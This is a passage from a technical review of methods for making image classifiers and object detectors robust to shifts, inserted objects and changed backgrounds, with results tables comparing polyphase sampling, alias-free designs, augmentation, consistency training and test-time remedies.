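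In *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2021) developed a matching layer for networks that shrink their feature maps and then enlarge them again, so that the output moves exactly with the input. They tested it on the reconstruction of medical scans. Because the design guarantees equivariance, the gain extended to images unlike the training data, while the gains from blurring or training on shifted copies did not.

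### Alias-free networks

Choosing a grid works for whole-pixel shifts, but camera movement can also shift the image by half a pixel, which changes the sampled values. Alias-free networks are designed to prevent aliasing at every step. They enlarge the feature map before each nonlinear step so that it can represent the higher frequencies the step will create. Afterwards, they filter out those frequencies and shrink the map to its original size.

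How well this works depends on the nonlinear step. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency:

sin²(ωx) = ½ − ½ cos(2ωx).

A map with twice as many positions can therefore hold the result without aliasing. Other polynomials also have a fixed upper limit on the frequencies they create, but a ReLU has none. AFC, the alias-free convolutional network that Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry presented in 2023, uses polynomials for this reason. Its guarantee covers both whole and fractional shifts, as long as they wrap around.

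*Alias-Free ViT* applies the idea to a transformer, XCiT. Instead of cutting the image into large patches in one step, the model shrinks it gradually, with a filter before each reduction. It has no position code, and it divides each map by a single standard deviation for the whole layer. Its attention compares channels, meaning the maps of different features, instead of comparing positions. For channels i and j, the comparison is

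Σₓ Kᵢ(x) Qⱼ(x),

where x runs over all positions. If the image shifts, K and Q shift together and the sum stays the same. The model uses these sums as weights to combine the value maps V, which move with the image, so the output moves too.

The table compares the ordinary model, a version with adaptive polyphase sampling and the alias-free version, all under wrap-around shifts on ImageNet:

| XCiT-Small | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, whole pixels (%) | Consistency, half pixels (%) | Training time (hours) |
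|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 69 |
| Polyphase | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 487 |

The alias-free model is not quite exact because it keeps GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Replacing GELU with polynomials reduced accuracy significantly. The model's main drawback is that it takes seven times as long to train as the ordinary model, mostly because its filters use Fourier transforms that run slowly on graphics cards. A developer who needs only whole-pixel stability gets most of the benefit from polyphase sampling, with much less training time.

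Some parameter-efficient changes help classifiers but don't suit detectors. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, averaged VGG-16's feature maps over all positions before classification. This cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05, although the pooling layers still caused a periodic sensitivity to shifts. Averaging over positions also discards an object's location, which a detector needs.

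*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training penalty that encourages a network's feature maps to change as the image does, for example when it is flipped or rescaled. The paper tested detection by freezing the trained network and building a new detector on top. This network had the best COCO accuracy of those compared, but the test did not measure whether the detections were steadier.

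### What happens when new pixels enter

The proofs for wrap-around shifts depend on the image keeping exactly the same pixels, which leaves sums, maxima and norms over the whole map unchanged. Moving a real camera replaces some of those pixels.

A short row shows how this can upset polyphase sampling. Suppose a scene contains the values 3 1 1 2 1 2 0, of which the camera sees six at a time. The layer keeps the candidate with the larger sum of squares, given here in brackets:

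| Change | Values in view | First candidate | Second candidate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 1 1 2 1 2 | 3 1 1 (11) | 1 2 2 (9) | 3 1 1 |
| Wrap-around shift | 1 1 2 1 2 3 | 1 2 2 (9) | 1 1 3 (11) | 1 1 3 |
| Camera movement | 1 1 2 1 2 0 | 1 2 2 (9) | 1 1 0 (2) | 1 2 2 |

After the wrap-around shift, the layer keeps the same three values in a different order. The camera movement, however, takes the 3 out of the image, so the layer switches to the other candidate and its whole output changes.

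An inserted object could have the same effect. Raising the last value in the first row from 2 to 3 would make the second candidate 1 2 3, with a sum of squares of 14, and the layer would then drop the 3 at the far left. A design that protects against shifts could therefore create a new link between distant objects. This is only arithmetic, and it would take a transplant test on such a network to show how often it matters.

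New pixels still change an alias-free network's features near the edge and any quantity it computes over the whole map, even though the network doesn't choose between grids. In tests by Shifman and Weiss, a random one-pixel camera shift changed AFC's label less than half as often as DINOv2's, but with shifts of up to nine pixels the rates were close, at 3.4 and 4.1 per cent. Alias-Free ViT also has no guarantee for realistic shifts, although it lost less accuracy than the other models in its comparison when the researchers chose the worst crop within six pixels.

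### Pasting objects into training pictures

A developer can also keep the same architecture and train it on objects in more varied places. Copy-paste augmentation cuts labelled objects out of training photographs and pastes them into others. This takes little extra work, because the labels come with the objects.

The evidence on where to paste objects into training images is mixed. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid found that random placement did not help with ordinary classes, but placing objects in suitable surroundings did. In 2021, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues reported that random placement was enough to improve strong models on COCO, both at finding objects and tracing their outlines.

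Differences in training could explain the disagreement. Ghiasi and colleagues also varied the size of the pictures very widely, so their networks were trained on objects at many scales as well as in odd places. Random placement probably helps by providing more examples of each object, but it also trains the network to rely less on surroundings, which hurts on ordinary photographs, where surroundings are a good clue. Which effect is larger could depend on how much the network still has to learn about the objects themselves. This is a conjecture, since the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

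The choice also depends on what the detector is for. Both studies judged success mainly by accuracy on ordinary photographs. If a detector must work against unfamiliar backgrounds, training it to rely less on the surroundings may be worth a small loss of accuracy against familiar ones.

### Retraining YOLO26M on edited pictures

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this more directly by training on the same kinds of edit that had caused detectors to fail. They retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, and then trained further copies on the same photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones. Each copy saw only one kind of edit. The table gives AP50 on 990 unedited photographs, and the robustness score on test images with the same kind of edit, where 1.0 means no loss:

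| Edit added to training | AP50, unedited photographs | Change in number of detections | Score on that edit, ordinary training → with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | | |
| New background | 89.9 | +36.1% | 0.35 → 0.39 |
| Displacement | 90.0 | +23.3% | 0.98 → 1.01 |
| Rotation | 89.9 | +29.2% | 0.59 → 0.82 |
| Shrinking | 90.3 | +22.3% | 0.82 → 0.94 |
| Enlarging | 88.8 | +26.1% | 1.10 → 1.07 |

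Training on rotated objects clearly helped with rotated objects, and the same goes for shrinking. There was little left to gain for displacement. For new backgrounds, the score barely improved, and the retrained detector still lost about 61 per cent of its AP50, compared with 65 per cent before. (YOLO26M scored 0.93 in the main background test, but that test used selected photographs with one labelled object each, which may have made it easier.)

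The improvement on unedited photographs is harder to interpret. AP50 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points for the edits in the table. The reported number of misses fell by 8.9 to 21.1 per cent, but it isn't independent of AP50.

Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that the gain must come from the edits, since the extra pictures contain no new objects. But every kind of edit helped by a similar amount, including plain noise backgrounds, which raised AP50 by 2.7 points. That would also happen if the one detector trained without edits had turned out worse than usual. The detectors trained with edits also had about 9 per cent more training steps, because they made the same number of passes through a larger set of pictures. Several runs of each version, and a control with 11,000 repeated ordinary photographs, would show whether the edits caused the gain.

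The number of detections rose by 22 to 36 per cent. A rise in the share of objects found from 87.7 to 90.3 per cent would add at most 3 per cent to the number of detections. The rest must be duplicates, false detections or real but unlabelled objects. These extras can have little effect on AP50 if their scores are low, but someone using the detector with a fixed score cut-off might still see them.

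### Training for the same features on every background

In *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two open-vocabulary detectors, GLIP and FIBER, to treat an object as the same when its background changes. Adding pictures with new backgrounds to the training data doesn't teach this by itself. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto about 145,000 generated backgrounds of seasons, skies and landscapes. Each training batch contained the same objects on several backgrounds.

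They then added a penalty for features that change with the background. Let f_ck be the features of class c in picture k, and let f_c be their average over the K pictures in the batch. For C classes, the penalty is

L = −(1/CK) Σ log [exp(sim(f_ck, f_c)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(f_ck, f_c′k′)/τ)].

Here "sim" measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction, and τ sets how sensitive the penalty is to differences. The denominator sums over all the classes and pictures in the batch. The penalty is low when the features of a dog on a snowy background are close to the average for dogs on all backgrounds and far from those of other classes.

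Li and colleagues tested the detectors on D³, in which a detector must find objects that match written descriptions, and on a version of D³ with changed backgrounds:

| Detector | AP before | AP with new pictures | AP with new pictures and penalty | Share of AP lost on changed backgrounds, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 19.1 | 23.2 | 30.0 | 12% → 1% |
| FIBER | 22.7 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 11% → 12% |

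For both detectors, the penalty contributed more to the gain than the new pictures did, so extra data doesn't explain all of it. Accuracy rose by more than half, and the finished detectors are no slower than before.

The evidence that training makes detectors less dependent on the background is weaker. After training, GLIP lost almost no accuracy when the background changed, but FIBER lost the same share as before, even though it had become much better at the task in general. The losses in the table are also underestimates, because a quarter of the pictures in the altered test set still had their original backgrounds. GLIP's true loss before training was probably nearer 16 per cent.

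The test backgrounds were new, but they came from the same process as the training backgrounds, so GLIP may have learned to deal with this kind of composite more than with unfamiliar scenes. Photographs of the same objects in different real places would be a better test.

### Merging detections from shifted copies

Users who can't retrain a detector can run it on several shifted copies of an image. Manfredi and Wang ran each detector on the four one-pixel shifts of every photograph, moved the boxes back to the photograph's original coordinates and merged them with non-maximum suppression (NMS). If the detector missed a dog in three versions but found it in the fourth, the dog would still appear in the result.

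AP rose from 34.6 to 35.6 for CenterNet, from 37.6 to 38.4 for Faster R-CNN and from 36.5 to 36.7 for RetinaNet, but the method took four times as long. Part of CenterNet's gain may come from the merging step itself, since CenterNet normally uses a simpler method than NMS to remove duplicates. False detections that appear in only one version can also survive merging, which limits the gain.

Manfredi and Wang did not measure whether the merged output was steadier, and four copies give only partial protection. If the camera moves one pixel to the right, two of the four new versions match two of the old ones, but the other two do not. A user would need 32 × 32 = 1,024 copies to cover every alignment with a total stride of 32. The result would be the same after any whole-pixel shift, apart from effects at the edge, but few users could run the detector on that many copies of each image.

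### Choosing a repeatable crop

Shifman and Weiss found a way to give a classifier the same input after a shift with less computation. Their method slides a window over the image, scores each possible crop and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels.

The method needs no retraining. Its score only has to make the choice repeatable and doesn't need to identify the object, so a fixed filter of random numbers worked about as well as one designed to pick out prominent regions.

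It fails when the winning crop leaves the picture or a better one enters. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the share of images that keep their output under every shift is at least

[(n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)]².

In an image n = 224 pixels wide and high, a square crop with sides of k = 140 pixels can start at 85 positions along each axis. If the image may shift by up to one pixel either way, there are 87 possible positions along each axis, and 83 of them are visible in every version. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it is always visible is (83/87)², or 91 per cent. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the chance falls to (67/103)², or 42 per cent.

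The real results are better, because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Label changed by the worst one-pixel shift, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.4 | 6.6 → 1.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.9 | 5.7 → 1.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 72.9 | 10.2 → 2.1 |

With the method, the worst one-pixel shift also changed the picture DINOv2 retrieved for only 4.9 per cent of images, down from 37.6 per cent. The method lowered accuracy modestly for DINOv2 but by about 5 points for the two ConvNeXt models. At nine pixels, the worst shift still changed DINOv2's label on 10.6 per cent of images, compared with 15.8 per cent without the method.

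Shifman and Weiss tested only classifiers. A detector couldn't use crops this small, because a 140-pixel crop contains only 39 per cent of a 224-pixel image and the detector would miss everything outside it. It might be enough to trim the edges so that the scene always has the same alignment with the stride. Cutting a 640-pixel image to 608 pixels leaves 33 starting positions, and the formula then guarantees (31/35)², or 78 per cent, for one-pixel shifts. The detector would lose some objects at the edge, and the original experiments don't show how well this would work.

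### Matching the repair to the failure

The table shows how each repair affects the three kinds of change. When an object is moved or inserted, a shift-proof design can help only with the object's alignment with the stride, because the new surroundings still affect the object's features.

| Repair | Whole-image shift | Moved or inserted object | New background | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | One-pixel AP gap about a third smaller | Alignment only | No | Up to 1.3 AP |
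| Polyphase sampling | Exact for whole-pixel, wrap-around shifts; tested on classifiers | Alignment only | No | Pooling about ten times slower |
| Alias-free design | Nearly exact for wrap-around shifts, including half pixels; tested on classifiers | Alignment only | No | Seven times the training time |
| Training on edited pictures | Not measured | Small gain for displacement | Small gain | More detections, some probably false |
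| Consistency training | Not measured | Not measured | Large gain in steadiness for one of two detectors | Generating the pictures |
| Merging shifted copies | Higher AP; steadiness not measured | Not measured | No | Four times the computation |
| Crop selection | Large gain at one pixel; tested on classifiers | No | No | 2 to 5 points of accuracy |

When a detector fails at particular positions in the frame, the suitable repairs are mirrored padding or more training weight near the border. Tsotsos's second pass is meant to reduce interference from neighbouring objects.

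No shift-proof architecture can solve the problem of a changed background, because equivariance only concerns an image and a shifted copy of it.
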